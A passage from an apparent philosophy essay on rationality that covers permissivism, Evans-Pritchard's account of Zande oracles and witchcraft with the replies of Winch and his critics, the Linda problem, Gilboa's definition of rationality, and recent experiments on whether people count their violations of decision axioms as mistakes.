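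Jackson contrasts the quarterback case with a coin toss, where the evidence for heads exactly balances the evidence for tails, so you should withhold judgement. The evidence about the quarterback is of several different kinds that don't add up to a single number. At best it supports a wide range of probabilities with 0.5 well inside it, so Jackson concludes that it doesn't require any one of the three attitudes. She also thinks that if spite and forgetfulness explain equally well why your spouse didn't unload the dishwasher after a tense morning, you can rationally believe either explanation.

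An obvious reply is that you should withhold judgement in these cases too. Jackson worries that this would leave us with too few beliefs, since much of our evidence is mixed. But the team can sign the quarterback without believing that he will succeed, because people often act on a good chance. The dishwasher case seems to count against her. Someone who accepts that forgetfulness explains the evidence just as well, and still believes it was spite, would have a hard time defending that belief to their spouse. *Extreme Permissivism Revisited* defends a position between Jackson's and full uniqueness, on which people can rationally differ in how confident they are, but the same evidence never permits both a belief and its opposite.

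If Jackson is right, anyone with the same evidence can rationally hold any of the three attitudes, whatever their priors, standards or later verdict. The options she describes therefore don't make rationality subjective in any of the usual senses of "rational for him".

### Several answers and any answer

Permissivists claim only that evidence sometimes permits more than one attitude. Forrester (2024), in *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support*, distinguishes narrow cases, in which only some attitudes are permissible, from wide ones, in which any attitude is. In narrow cases, permissivists have to explain why the permitted range ends where it does. If some evidence permits any degree of belief from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, they have to explain what is wrong with a degree just above 0.8. Forrester also asks why evidence precise enough to fix the edges of the range can't fix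 a single answer.

Schultheis (2018), in *Belief and Evidence*, raises a related problem about people whose opinions lie at the edge of the permitted range. Permissivists could answer both problems by saying that the edges are vague. Forrester rejects this answer, but it seems reasonable. Some men are clearly bald even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald.

A permissivist could escape Forrester's demand completely by permitting every attitude on any evidence, but the emptiness objection would then apply. Permissivists who appeal to standards don't go this far. As Smith points out, they can regard some approaches to evidence as unacceptable.

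How wide the range should be may depend on what we want the word "rational" for. Sinan Dogramaci and Sophie Horowitz think we call beliefs rational partly so that we can rely on one another. If everyone who counts as rational uses the same reliable rules, you can trust a rational stranger's conclusion almost as if you had reached it yourself. They argue that only uniqueness fully secures this. Smith replies that a community whose members all used the same rules would have no protection if those rules were bad. In *Permissive metaepistemology*, Thorstad (2019) argues that permissivists can also explain the value of calling beliefs rational. In the abstract of a talk, *What Is at Stake in the Permissivism Debate?*, Schoenfield suggests that on some views the dispute has come close to being "merely verbal".

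However, allowing several reasonable answers is substantively different from allowing any answer. A juror who votes to convict can accept that a colleague's doubts are reasonable and still criticise a third juror who wants to convict because of the defendant's star sign. Likewise, to defend the man who prays for a lottery win, a permissivist would have to show that his way of weighing nineteen years of losses is reasonable, not just that reasonable people disagree.

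## Anthropological fieldwork on the Azande and what it was taken to prove

The man who prays for a lottery win might live among people who all weigh his losses as he does. On the own-standards view, he and his neighbours would be rational as long as they kept to their shared rules. Philosophers looking for a real community of this kind usually turn to the Azande, who live in South Sudan, the Democratic Republic of Congo and the Central African Republic. The British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard spent about twenty months with them in the late 1920s and published *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* in 1937.

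The Azande blamed witchcraft for most misfortunes, but they also knew about ordinary causes. Evans-Pritchard, in *The Notion of Witchcraft explains Unfortunate Events*, gives the example of an old granary that collapses on the people sitting under it. Everyone knew that termites had eaten the supports and that the people had gone there for the shade. For the Azande, witchcraft explained why the granary fell just when those people were underneath. Europeans would call that a coincidence and have no further explanation. The Azande didn't accept witchcraft as an excuse for everything. Evans-Pritchard only once heard a man blame it for his own offence, a lie he had told, and everybody present laughed at him.

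### The poison oracle

The Azande consulted oracles to find out who was bewitching them. Evans-Pritchard (1935), in *Witchcraft*, explains that they gave the oracles only the names of people they were on bad terms with. Unless someone had died, the matter ended once the accused said he was sorry and hadn't known, and blew some water from his mouth as a sign of goodwill.

The most trusted oracle used *benge*, a poison made from a forest creeper. The Pitt Rivers Museum's *Consulting the Zande benge oracle* compares the poison to strychnine. Evans-Pritchard's *Bruxaria, Oráculos e Magia entre os Azande* (2005), a Portuguese translation of the abridged book, describes a consultation. An operator, usually a boy of twelve to sixteen, squeezed the poison into a chicken's beak. A questioner then spoke to the poison inside the bird, sometimes for several minutes, setting out the facts as he would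 in a prince's court. Both had to avoid sex and certain foods for some days beforehand.

Suppose the question was whether a man had committed adultery. The questioner told the poison to kill the chicken if the man was guilty and to spare it if he was innocent. A serious case needed a second chicken, with the instructions reversed. When the first had died, the questioner told the poison to spare the second if the verdict was true. The verdict was valid only if one bird died and the other lived.

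Evans-Pritchard reports that the two tests contradicted each other nearly half the time. If each chicken had an even chance of dying, the tests would disagree half the time on average, so the second test confirmed the first about as often as a coin toss would have.

At one session he attended, people asked where a man called Bamina could safely live. They first asked whether Bamina would die if he moved to his new homestead, and the chicken died, which meant yes. They got the same answer about staying in his old one. When they asked about a settlement called Ndoruma's, the chicken lived, which meant no, but the second test contradicted that answer. One man suggested that the oracle was tired, like a chief who had been hearing cases for hours. Another thought it had foreseen some serious misfortune other than death.

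The Azande expected failures like this and had many ways to explain them. Someone might have broken a taboo or picked the wrong kind of creeper, the poison might be old, or a witch might be interfering. A failed verdict could therefore strengthen a person's belief in taboos and witches without weakening his trust in oracles. People also seldom asked questions that events could settle. A man who was told he would die if he built a new house didn't build it, so he never found out whether the answer was right.

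The Azande tested individual batches of poison. Under a full moon, a man might give some to a chicken and ask whether he was going to fly up and pierce the moon with his spears that day. If the chicken died, which meant yes, he knew the poison was bad. But the Azande never used such tests to ask whether poison could answer questions at all.

Evans-Pritchard concluded that the Azande's belief in witchcraft was "perfectly coherent", and also that a witch has "no real existence". He thought the Azande reasoned very well within their beliefs but had no other terms in which to question them. In *Theory, Rationality, and Relativism*, Johnston reports that the philosopher Michael Polanyi compared such systems to a dictionary. If you doubt that a word means anything, the dictionary explains it using other words that you don't currently doubt. A Zande who doubted an oracle's verdict could similarly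 rely on his other beliefs about oracles.

Up to this point, the Azande fit the subjective-input view. Someone who has heard about witches all his life from everyone he trusts may be as rational as the man who drinks petrol because he believes it is gin. Philosophers became more interested in another Zande belief, which seemed inconsistent.

### Witches and their clans

The Azande thought of witchcraft as a substance in a witch's belly, which relatives could look for after death. A male witch passed it to all his sons, and a female witch to all her daughters. The problem that Evans-Pritchard noticed runs as follows:

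1. A man can inherit witchcraft only from his father, and every son of a male witch inherits it.
2. The men of a clan all descend from one ancestor through the male line.
3. So if one man in the clan is a witch, his father was too, and so on back to the ancestor, who must have passed witchcraft down to every man in the clan.

By the same reasoning, if one autopsy finds no witchcraft, nobody in the clan is a witch. The Azande accepted neither conclusion. In practice they suspected only a witch's close paternal relatives.

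When Evans-Pritchard put the argument to the Azande, they followed it but weren't troubled. A convicted man's relatives might reply that he was a bastard and so didn't belong to their clan. Or a man might have the substance all his life but never use it, in which case his witchcraft was "cold". Above all, the question seldom came up, because people asked the oracle whether a man was bewitching someone now, not whether he was a witch by birth.

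Some philosophers took this case to show that even logic varies between cultures. *Partial Structures and the Logic of Azande* (2011) describes how critics of that view seemed forced either to accept it or to join the "imperialists" who called the Azande irrational. The replies that Evans-Pritchard recorded suggest that critics can avoid both options. Relatives who call a witch a bastard reason that if he were their kinsman, they would be witches too, and since they aren't, he can't be their kinsman. That inference is valid in standard logic. It is also suspiciously convenient, and Evans-Pritchard thought other people were unlikely to accept it, so the Azande could evidently recognise a poor excuse.

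Evans-Pritchard found a second contradiction in how the Azande avenged deaths. When a man died, his family used magic to kill the witch responsible. Someone nearby would eventually die, and the family would be satisfied that their magic had worked. But the second person's family would blame that death on another witch and start again. Few people noticed the contradiction, because families kept the names of their victims secret. According to *Spiders In and Out of Court*, only the princes and the king heard both explanations of the same death, and they didn't discuss the problem. When Evans-Pritchard raised it with a prince called Gangura, the prince smiled and admitted that the system wasn't perfect.

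### Winch's objection

The British philosopher Peter Winch thought Evans-Pritchard had no right to call these beliefs mistaken. Winch begins his essay "Understanding a Primitive Society" (1964) with the difficulty of making sense, in our own terms, of institutions whose standards of rationality seem "quite at odds with our own" (quoted in Lukes, *Synopsis of Winch*).

Mounce (1973), in *Understanding a Primitive Society*, points out that Evans-Pritchard and Winch agreed about much. Both accepted that a European who thinks rain has natural causes usually hasn't investigated it, but has learned from his society what an explanation of rain looks like, just as a Zande has from his. They disagreed because Evans-Pritchard added that the European explanation fits reality and the Zande one doesn't. Winch replied that people distinguish between the real and the unreal within a language and a way of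 life. Scientists have their own way of drawing the distinction, which works for scientific hypotheses, but Winch saw no reason to apply it to practices that aren't attempts at science.

Winch compared Zande rites to Christian prayer. A Christian who asks for something and adds "if it be thy will" isn't testing a method of getting it, and her faith doesn't fail if she doesn't get it. Winch thought prayer could free her from depending on what she had asked for. Zande rites for the crops might similarly express an acceptance that crops can fail however well people tend them. According to *Witchcraft in Modern Africa*, Winch held that African witchcraft is no more a theory of nature than the doctrine of divine Providence is.

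Winch used the clan puzzle as evidence. If the Azande had been building a theory, a contradiction should have bothered them. It didn't, so he thought the European who pushed their ideas where they wouldn't naturally go had misunderstood them. He accepted that any intelligible practice must be consistent in some sense, but thought we have to look at the practice to see what counts as consistency there.

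Winch's account suits some prayers better than it suits the oracle. The people who asked where Bamina should live wanted to know whether he would die. Winch could answer that they were asking about witchcraft rather than predicting events, and Evans-Pritchard says consultations were mainly about mystical forces. But the Azande believed that those forces killed people, and they moved house because of the answers. The man who prays for a lottery win has the same problem. If he prays as Winch's Christian does, a thousand losses are no evidence against his faith, but his faith also gives him no reason to expect to win.

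### What interpreters have to share

Martin Hollis and Steven Lukes replied to views like Winch's in two 1967 essays. They argued that if the Azande had shared none of our standards, nobody could have found out what they believed.

An anthropologist who wants to learn the local word for rain has to assume that people standing in the rain can usually tell that it is raining, and that they usually say what they think. She can translate a word as "not" only if people who accept a sentence generally reject the same sentence with that word added. Hollis called these shared beliefs and inferences a bridgehead. The anthropologist has to establish one before she can discover stranger beliefs about witches.

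Lukes concluded that some criteria of rationality, those concerning truth and logic, must hold in any society that has a language, while others depend on context. A Zande belief could therefore satisfy local rules about oracles and still be irrational by the universal criteria.

The American philosopher Donald Davidson generalized the argument in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974). He argued that the principle of charity, which people often treat as good manners, is necessary for interpreting anyone. Suppose a friend with good eyesight watches a ketch sail by and admires the "handsome yawl". (Both boats have two masts, but the smaller mast stands in a different place.) He may have mistaken one boat for the other, but if he has a clear view, he more likely uses the word "yawl" differently from you. You can work this out only by assuming that he sees roughly what you see. Davidson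 inferred that we can make sense of disagreements only against a background of agreement, and that it makes no sense to suppose people have a way of thinking wholly unlike ours.

It is better to attribute to the Azande mistakes that we can understand someone making than to interpret them so that everything they say is true. If we made everything they say true, we could not report their belief in witches, because there are no witches. That belief is easy to understand in a person whose parents, neighbours and princes all share it.

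The sociologist David Bloor thought that philosophers had exaggerated how odd the clan case was. In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), he imagined a foreign anthropologist who argues that bomber pilots are murderers, since murderers are people who deliberately kill others and bomber pilots do that. Most of us can follow this argument, but we would reject the conclusion by drawing distinctions about war and duty. The Azande did much the same when someone threatened an institution they valued. Bloor concluded that they think as we do but have different institutions, and that logic alone doesn't determine which arguments a society will act on.

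In 1982 David Bloor and Barry Barnes attacked the idea that translation needs a "bridgehead" of beliefs shared by both cultures. They argued that an anthropologist can learn a language the way children learn their first one, without translating it from another. The Karam of New Guinea have a word, *yakt*, that covers bats and most birds but not the cassowary. English has no equivalent, but an outsider can learn to use it. This is a good point against requiring exact translation, though the outsider still has to see the same bats as her teachers and notice when they correct her.

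Stephen Stich made a different objection in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990). We have no trouble understanding a gambler who thinks that red is due because black has come up five times, although he is reasoning badly. Stich argued that we can attribute beliefs to people as long as they are similar enough to us, and that similarity comes in degrees. If so, we can't attribute beliefs to people whose reasoning we can't follow at all, but we can attribute them to people who reason very oddly. Our ability to understand others also doesn't prove that the standards we share with them are good ones, since the gambler might find it easiest to understand people who make the same mistake.

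### An experiment on contradiction

The Azande were indifferent to one particular contradiction, but in 1999 the psychologists Kaiping Peng and Richard Nisbett claimed that whole cultures differ in how they deal with contradictions in general. They asked Chinese and American students what they thought about everyday conflicts, including one between mothers and daughters with different values and one between schoolwork and having fun. They counted an answer as "dialectical" if it addressed both sides and tried to reconcile them. For the conflict between mothers and daughters, 72 percent of the Chinese answers and 26 percent of the American ones were dialectical. For the conflict between schoolwork and fun, the figures were 40 and 12 percent.

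In another of their five studies, students rated how plausible they found various research findings. Some saw only one finding on a topic, while others saw two that seemed to conflict. Compared with compatriots who saw only one, Americans who saw both had more confidence in the stronger finding, and Chinese students who saw both had more confidence in the weaker one. Neither reaction makes much sense, because evidence against a claim shouldn't make it more believable. If these results are right, the two groups have different habits of reasoning, and both can lead to mistakes.

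The first study was probably not about contradiction. A mother and a daughter can both be partly to blame, and someone who says so hasn't contradicted herself. The same applies to an example Johnston uses to play down the importance of consistency. If you ask whether a woman loves a man and a friend answers "she does and she doesn't", you would normally take this to mean that she loves him in some ways and not in others.

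Later researchers struggled to repeat the results. Peng and Nisbett had also reported that Chinese students liked paradoxical proverbs more, such as "too humble is half proud". In 2006, Friedman, Chen and Vaid found no such difference, and their evidence suggested that people in both groups liked those proverbs because they sounded poetic. In 2015, Hugo Mercier and colleagues ran versions of two of the original experiments and a new one with Chinese and French participants, and the two groups behaved similarly. So this research only weakly supports the claim that Chinese and Western students treat contradictions differently.

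### From different standards to equally good ones

The evidence that standards differ is stronger for the Azande, although philosophers have relied heavily on one account of them, Evans-Pritchard's. Sharrock, in *Perennial arguments about intelligibility and rationality*, remarks that Winch's critics bring up the Azande at least as often as his followers do. Other anthropologists have thought Evans-Pritchard's account too tidy. *Witchcraft and selfcraft* reports a suggestion by Eva Gillies, the editor of his abridged book, that he made Zande society look more stable than it was. Geschiere, rereading Evans-Pritchard, noticed a contrast between his orderly "explanatory system" and the uncertainty and disorder that researchers now emphasise.

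To apply the own-standards view to the Azande, we need to know whose standards count as Zande standards, and that isn't obvious. Evans-Pritchard met people who doubted the honesty of the princes who controlled the oracles, and a few who thought the whole system of vengeance was unsound. If a Zande is rational when he follows his community's rules, we have to decide whether those rules include the doubters'.

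Even if every Zande had agreed, it wouldn't follow that their standards were as good as any others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that diversity doesn't lead to relativism by itself, although relativism is attractive because it spares us from explaining who is wrong. A relativist also needs an argument that fieldwork can't supply, such as that there is no neutral ground for judging between standards.

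Some philosophers have argued that the standards aren't equally good. In an essay Johnston discusses, Charles Taylor thought that cultures with a tradition of detached theory, such as modern science, achieve practical successes that other cultures can't ignore. She replies that this is a secular version of the old argument that we won because God was on our side. People can also know how to do something and prefer not to. The Chinese used gunpowder for fireworks, and the Amish live close to modern technology but decline much of it.

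Johnston is right that technical success doesn't show that one way of life is better than another. But we can compare two methods without ranking whole societies if people use both for the same purpose. The Azande wanted to know where a man could live without dying, and they already rejected any batch of poison that gave absurd answers. The oracle's two tests disagreed about as often as chance would predict, which counts against it by that standard.

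## Experiments that let people judge their own choices

The Azande threw away poison that gave absurd answers, so critics could judge the oracle partly by the Azande's own test. Psychologists who study reasoning have more often judged people by logic or probability theory, whether or not those people accepted either. In 1981 the Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that no experiment of this kind could show ordinary people to be irrational, because the standard has to come from their own intuitions.

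### Linda the bank teller

The best-known example appeared two years later, when Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda to 142 students. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked the students which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85 percent of the students chose it.

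Cohen's argument, which he had made about earlier experiments of the same sort, runs roughly as follows:

1. To find out what good reasoning is, we have to start from people's considered intuitions about particular inferences and look for rules that fit them.
2. To find out how well people are able to reason, psychologists have to start from the same intuitions, ignoring slips caused by haste or distraction.
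3. So the rules that describe people's underlying ability will also be the rules of good reasoning.
4. So when people give a wrong answer in an experiment, they have slipped or lack some training, or else the experimenter has misjudged what the right answer is.

He compared this to grammar. Linguists work out the grammar of English from what its speakers find acceptable. A speaker can make a slip of the tongue, but it would be odd to say that nearly all English speakers have the wrong grammar.

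Someone defending the students in this way could say they misunderstood the question. They may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, or "probable" to mean "plausible". This explanation has some support, because far fewer people make the mistake when researchers ask how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers. But Tversky and Kahneman showed 58 people an argument for each answer, one saying that all feminist bank tellers are bank tellers and the other that Linda resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. About two thirds preferred the second argument, so for them the mistake wasn't just carelessness.

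Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett had already raised a more general problem in 1980. They were replying to Nelson Goodman, who thought that a rule of inference is justified if it fits the inferences we accept on reflection. Their example was the gambler's fallacy, the belief that red is due after a run of black. People can accept this as a general rule as well as in particular cases. Stich and Nisbett found it in a logic textbook from 1874, whose author taught that if one face of a die hasn't come up in very many throws, it becomes almost certain to come up. He had presumably thought about the rule, so it was justified by Goodman's test, but anyone who bet by it would do no better than by guessing.

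Cohen could answer that the textbook's author hadn't reflected enough, since he probably also believed that dice have no memory. That may be true. But if we keep asking for more reflection until someone reaches the right answer, we must already know what the right answer is. Stich and Nisbett suggested looking instead at the considered practice of experts. This lets us say that the author was wrong, but we still have to decide who the experts are, and a gambler might regard other gamblers as experts.

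Keith Stanovich and Richard West looked instead at who gives the standard answers. If wrong answers were only random slips, they should have little to do with ability. If experimenters were using the wrong rule, able people might disagree with them most often. In one study, 121 of 150 students made the mistake about Linda, and they averaged 82 points lower on the SAT, the American college admission test, than the other 29. Stanovich and West found the same pattern on many other tasks, though not on some problems about how common something is in the population. They thought this supported the standard answers, and it does give some support, but students who do well on tests may also be better at guessing what a tester wants.

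### Gilboa's definition

Cohen took the standard from people in general, while Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler take it from each person separately. In *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Gilboa (2014) calls behaviour irrational for a person if she feels uneasy or embarrassed when someone shows her an analysis of her choices, and rational for her otherwise. Tversky suggested the word "embarrassed". Gilboa (2010) gives a shorter version in *Questions in Decision Theory*, where the test is whether the analysis makes her want to change her behaviour.

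The analysis can't include new facts. A woman who makes a sensible bet and loses may wish she hadn't made it, but that doesn't make the bet irrational. The analysis must also be one she could have done herself when she decided.

In Gilboa's view, people judge on reflection whether their own choices are rational. Unlike most economists, he lets people decide which kinds of consistency they care about, as well as what they want. Some people may value transitivity more than others do, just as some value wealth more.

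Gilboa illustrates the definition by comparing framing effects with chess. Framing effects are differences in choice caused only by wording, as in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. Gilboa has taught many classes in which students showed such effects, and none tried to defend their choices. He therefore expects framing effects to be irrational for most people.

In 1913 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo showed that in chess either White has a strategy that always wins, or Black has one, or each side can guarantee at least a draw. Which of these is true follows logically from the rules. Standard economic theory assumes that people know everything that follows logically from what they know, so every chess player violates it. But the calculation isn't practicable, so players aren't embarrassed by this, and learning Zermelo's theorem doesn't improve their play. Gilboa thinks the word "irrational"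 would be of little use if it applied to all chess players.

Gilboa's main reason for the definition is also practical. Psychologists have shown that people violate every axiom of decision theory. Economists can respond by changing the theory to fit how people behave, or by teaching people to follow the theory. Teaching an axiom makes sense if people regret violating it once they have heard the case for it. If they don't, they will probably go on behaving as before, and the theory has to change. The behaviour Gilboa calls irrational is therefore the behaviour that education might reduce. The term does apply to some behaviour, because people are often embarrassed by their violations.

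Gilboa admits that the definition has weaknesses. We can't tell whether people are rational just by watching what they choose, and they might hide or fake their embarrassment. Theorists also can't work out by reasoning alone which axioms rationality requires, since the answer may vary with education and culture.

The most serious weakness of the subjective definition concerns intelligence. Gilboa imagines two people, A and B, who both make the choices between lotteries that Allais thought reasonable. A decision theorist explains the independence axiom to them. A understands it and wants to change her choices, but B doesn't understand it. Under the subjective definition, the theorist has to conclude that A was irrational and B was rational.

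B's excuse resembles the chess player's, since neither could have carried out the analysis. But a chess player knows his play isn't perfect, and would usually take a better move if someone pointed it out, whereas B doesn't know there is anything to improve. If a better teacher succeeds with him next week, his old choices will turn out to have been irrational, even though the choices themselves haven't changed. Knowing that B didn't respond may help a theorist decide what to teach, but it wouldn't help a friend decide whether to choose as B did.

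The definition also tests only a choice that someone has made or is about to make. Two opposite choices could both pass, which is a drawback for anyone who is still deliberating. Gilboa and his colleagues later separated two ideas:

- A decision is **subjectively rational** for a person if nobody can convince her that it is wrong.
- A decision is **objectively rational** if one could convince any reasonable person that it is right.

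Suppose a woman's only aim is to live as long as possible. Gilboa thinks it is objectively rational for her not to smoke, because the evidence would convince almost anyone who shared her aim. In 2014 he thought people still disagreed about the health effects of mobile phones. Either using one or avoiding it would therefore be subjectively rational for her, but neither would be objectively rational.

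Gilboa uses "objective" in an unusual sense, in which a judgement is more objective the more we can expect other people to agree with it. He imagines two people who each guess that a room is ten metres wide. Their agreement might be a coincidence, but if they measure the room with a tape, they will also expect ten strangers to get the same answer. Gilboa accepts that this definition makes objective rationality depend on the society, and considers that an advantage for social science. But it also means that in a town where everyone trusted horoscopes, it could be objectively rational to consult one before getting married.

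### Arguing with people about Allais

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky ran a test of this kind in 1974. They gave 29 people a version of Allais's choices, with imaginary money. Each person then read an argument against their choices and chose again. Violating the sure-thing principle was still the most common pattern.

That sample was small, and the choices were hypothetical. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) describes more recent experiments by Humphrey and Kruse, who used real payments and also found that violations often persist. In the first, 60 of 147 people initially violated the principle. They read an argument like Savage's for following it, and 32 of them switched. The other 87 read an argument like Allais's for violating it, and 33 of them switched. Total violations barely changed, from 60 to 61.

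Before people read the arguments, neither kind of violation was clearly more common. Afterward, 50 of the 61 people who violated the principle did so in the way that Allais defended.

These results are a problem for Gilboa's definition, because whether a choice counts as rational for someone seems to depend partly on which argument she happens to hear. The 32 people who changed their minds after reading Savage's argument seem to have been irrational at first. If so, the people who gave up the principle after reading Allais's argument were irrational when they followed it. Some people may have switched only to please the experimenters, but that probably isn't the whole explanation, because Savage's argument changed 53 percent of its readers' choices in its favor, and Allais's changed only 36 percent.

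### Choosing rules before choosing lotteries

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, changed the order. They first asked people which rules they wanted their choices to follow, and only then looked for conflicts. Their main experiment had 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, and three stages:

1. **Rules.** Participants saw pictures of rules, with coloured circles standing for unknown lotteries that paid between $0 and $30. For each rule, they could let it make a choice for them or make that choice themselves.
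2. **Lotteries.** They made 33 choices between lotteries, many of them modelled on earlier experiments in which people violated the axioms.
3. **Conflicts.** When a participant's choices broke a rule that she had accepted, she saw both on the screen. She could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

Any of these decisions could determine how much a participant earned. The rules included transitivity and independence, along with four other axioms:

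- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** Taking away a lottery that you didn't choose shouldn't change your choice. (The polite woman with the cake broke this rule.)
- **Stochastic dominance:** You should choose a lottery if it gives you a better chance of winning more than any given amount.
- **Branch independence:** If two lotteries have a part in common, changing that part in both shouldn't affect your choice.
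- **Consistency:** You should choose the same way each time you face the same pair.

The researchers also included the opposite of each axiom to check that participants weren't simply accepting every rule. Under the opposite of transitivity, for example, someone who chooses A over B and B over C has to choose C over A.

Between 82 and 90 percent of participants accepted each axiom, and 60 percent accepted all six. Only 5 to 15 percent accepted the opposite of any given axiom. But accepting an axiom didn't make people better at following it. Those who had accepted an axiom violated it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who hadn't accepted it, a difference that could be due to chance.

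One question offered a choice between a 40 percent chance of $6 and a 20 percent chance of $10. Another added a third option, a 20 percent chance of $7, which is obviously worse than the same chance of $10. Eighteen people had accepted the rule about irrelevant alternatives but chose differently when the third option was there. After seeing that their choices conflicted with the rule, 15 changed their choices to fit it, three changed nothing, and nobody dropped the rule.

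People's lottery choices conflicted with the six axioms 468 times. In 47 percent of these conflicts, people changed their choices to fit the axiom, and in 13 percent they dropped the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations are often mistakes by people's own standards. Savage took the same view of his own first answers to Allais's problem, although he thought that in one sense preferences can't be in error.

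In another 37 percent of cases, people left the conflict as it was. They may have been tired, since they did this somewhat more often at their last opportunity than at their first, though that difference could be due to chance. It is hard to say what Gilboa's definition implies about them, because they kept their choices after seeing the analysis but still wanted a rule that those choices broke.

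### One axiom at a time

Nielsen and Rehbeck pooled the six axioms in their main results. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reproduced those results from the original data and then analyzed each axiom separately. They also corrected for some people having many more conflicts than others. For each axiom, they tested whether people changed their lottery choices to fit it more often than to fit its opposite. The table combines the results of this test with Nielsen and Rehbeck's figures.

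| Axiom | Accepted it | Conflicts | Changed lotteries to fit | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict | Significantly more changes than for its opposite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% | Yes |
| Transitivity | 83% | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | Yes |
| Consistency | 85% | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% | No |
| Branch independence | 82% | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% | No |
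| Independence | 83% | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | No |
| Stochastic dominance | 90% | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% | No |

Bayle and colleagues conclude that people see their violations as mistakes only for the first two axioms. That seems too strong for consistency, where people resolved 79 percent of conflicts by changing their lottery choices, the highest rate in the table. The comparison with the opposite rule fails because so few people accepted that rule that it produced only seven conflicts. Branch independence had only one test question, and it passes under Nielsen and Rehbeck's own statistical method.

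The doubts about independence and stochastic dominance are better founded, because those axioms produced many conflicts and people usually didn't change their lotteries. In one question about dominance, the two lotteries were:

- a 90 percent chance of $9.75, a 5 percent chance of $1.50 and a 5 percent chance of $1.25
- an 85 percent chance of $9.75, a 5 percent chance of $9 and a 10 percent chance of $1.25

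The first lottery is better because, for any amount, it gives at least as high a chance of winning more than that amount, and for some amounts it gives a higher chance. Yet 59 people who had accepted the rule chose the second lottery. When Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them the conflict, 20 changed their choice, 11 dropped the rule and 27 kept both. It's hard to think of a good reason to want the second lottery. Many of these people were probably attracted by the $9 and didn't see why the rule favoured the first lottery.

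Bayle and colleagues give a similar explanation. Dominance, independence and branch independence all involve mixtures of lotteries, so people may find it harder to see when they have violated these principles. But Bayle and colleagues also suggest that people who violate independence are rejecting it as a standard, which is a different explanation. Someone who rejects independence understands it and disagrees, as Allais did, whereas someone who can't see the conflict is in the same position as Gilboa's B. We can't tell from the figures how many people there are of each kind.

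Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment with 451 Americans, testing only the rule about irrelevant alternatives. Participants who had accepted the rule and broken it resolved 21 percent of their violations, on average, by changing their lotteries. For the opposite rule, the figure was 7 percent. The experiment therefore replicated the original finding for this axiom, but with a much smaller effect than in the laboratory.

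However, 78 percent of the new participants accepted the axiom and 51 percent accepted its opposite. At least 29 percent must have accepted both, although the two rules always require different choices. Some of them may have clicked through quickly or not understood the pictures.

Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran an online experiment on the independence axiom with 500 people. Of these, 75 percent accepted independence and 25 percent accepted its opposite. When people's lottery choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, they changed the choices to fit the rule in 31 percent of cases, whether the rule was independence or its opposite.

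The participants also took a test of cognitive reflection, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. Among people who scored below average, 36 percent changed their lottery choices to fit independence and 17 percent dropped independence. Those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either. This doesn't fit well with the idea, supported by Stanovich and West's results, that better reasoners come to accept the standard rules. But people who did better on questions about the instructions were more likely to accept independence in the first place.

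### People who meant it

Herweg and colleagues thought Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment had made the axioms look too attractive, so they ran a modified version with students in Bonn. They tested four axioms, left out the absurd opposites, and called each axiom a "choice assistant" instead of a rule. At the end, participants could revise all their choices, whether or not they had broken an axiom they had accepted.

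The lotteries also differed in that participants could see which outcomes of two lotteries would occur together, which gave them a possible reason to violate an axiom. In one question, both lotteries could pay nothing, €9 or €30, and the chance of €30 was the same in both. The first was slightly better because it had a 38 percent chance of paying nothing, compared with 42 percent for the second. But there was a 20 percent chance that the first would pay nothing while the second paid €30. Someone who dreads that kind of regret might deliberately choose the second.

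Acceptance was lower for most of the axioms. Of 237 participants, 83 percent accepted stochastic dominance, 68 percent transitivity, 54 percent consistency and 40 percent branch independence. As in the earlier experiment, people who had accepted an axiom violated it about as often as people who hadn't.

Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up accepting the axiom and changing her choices to fit it. They called it intentional if she ended up not accepting the axiom and still violating it. Among the cases where they could classify a person's violations of an axiom as one or the other, about 70 percent were intentional. The exception was dominance, for which mistakes and intentional violations were about equally common.

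They also tried to classify each participant as a whole, and could do so for 107 of the 237. The other 130 behaved in mixed or puzzling ways. Among the 107 they classified, 26 never violated an axiom, 26 made only mistakes, and 55 violated at least one axiom intentionally without making any mistakes. The deliberate violators were just over half of those classified, but only 23 percent of all participants. An abstract called *The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes* reports similar results, but it seems to describe an early stage of the same project, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence.

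Much of the disagreement between Herweg and colleagues and Nielsen and Rehbeck comes from whom each study counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck looked only at conflicts, so they left out people who had never accepted the axiom. When Herweg and colleagues did the same with their own data, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for every axiom, including from 73 to 43 percent for transitivity.

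Including people who never accepted an axiom makes sense, because they are the most likely to reject it. But people can turn down a choice assistant without rejecting its principle. A woman might think transitivity is an excellent rule and still want to choose her own lotteries. If she then violates it without noticing and doesn't bother to revise her choices, she counts as an intentional violator. In about 90 percent of cases, people's final decision about an axiom matched their first. Some had surely thought about it again, but others may just have wanted to finish.

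### Whether people accept a rule because it is a rule

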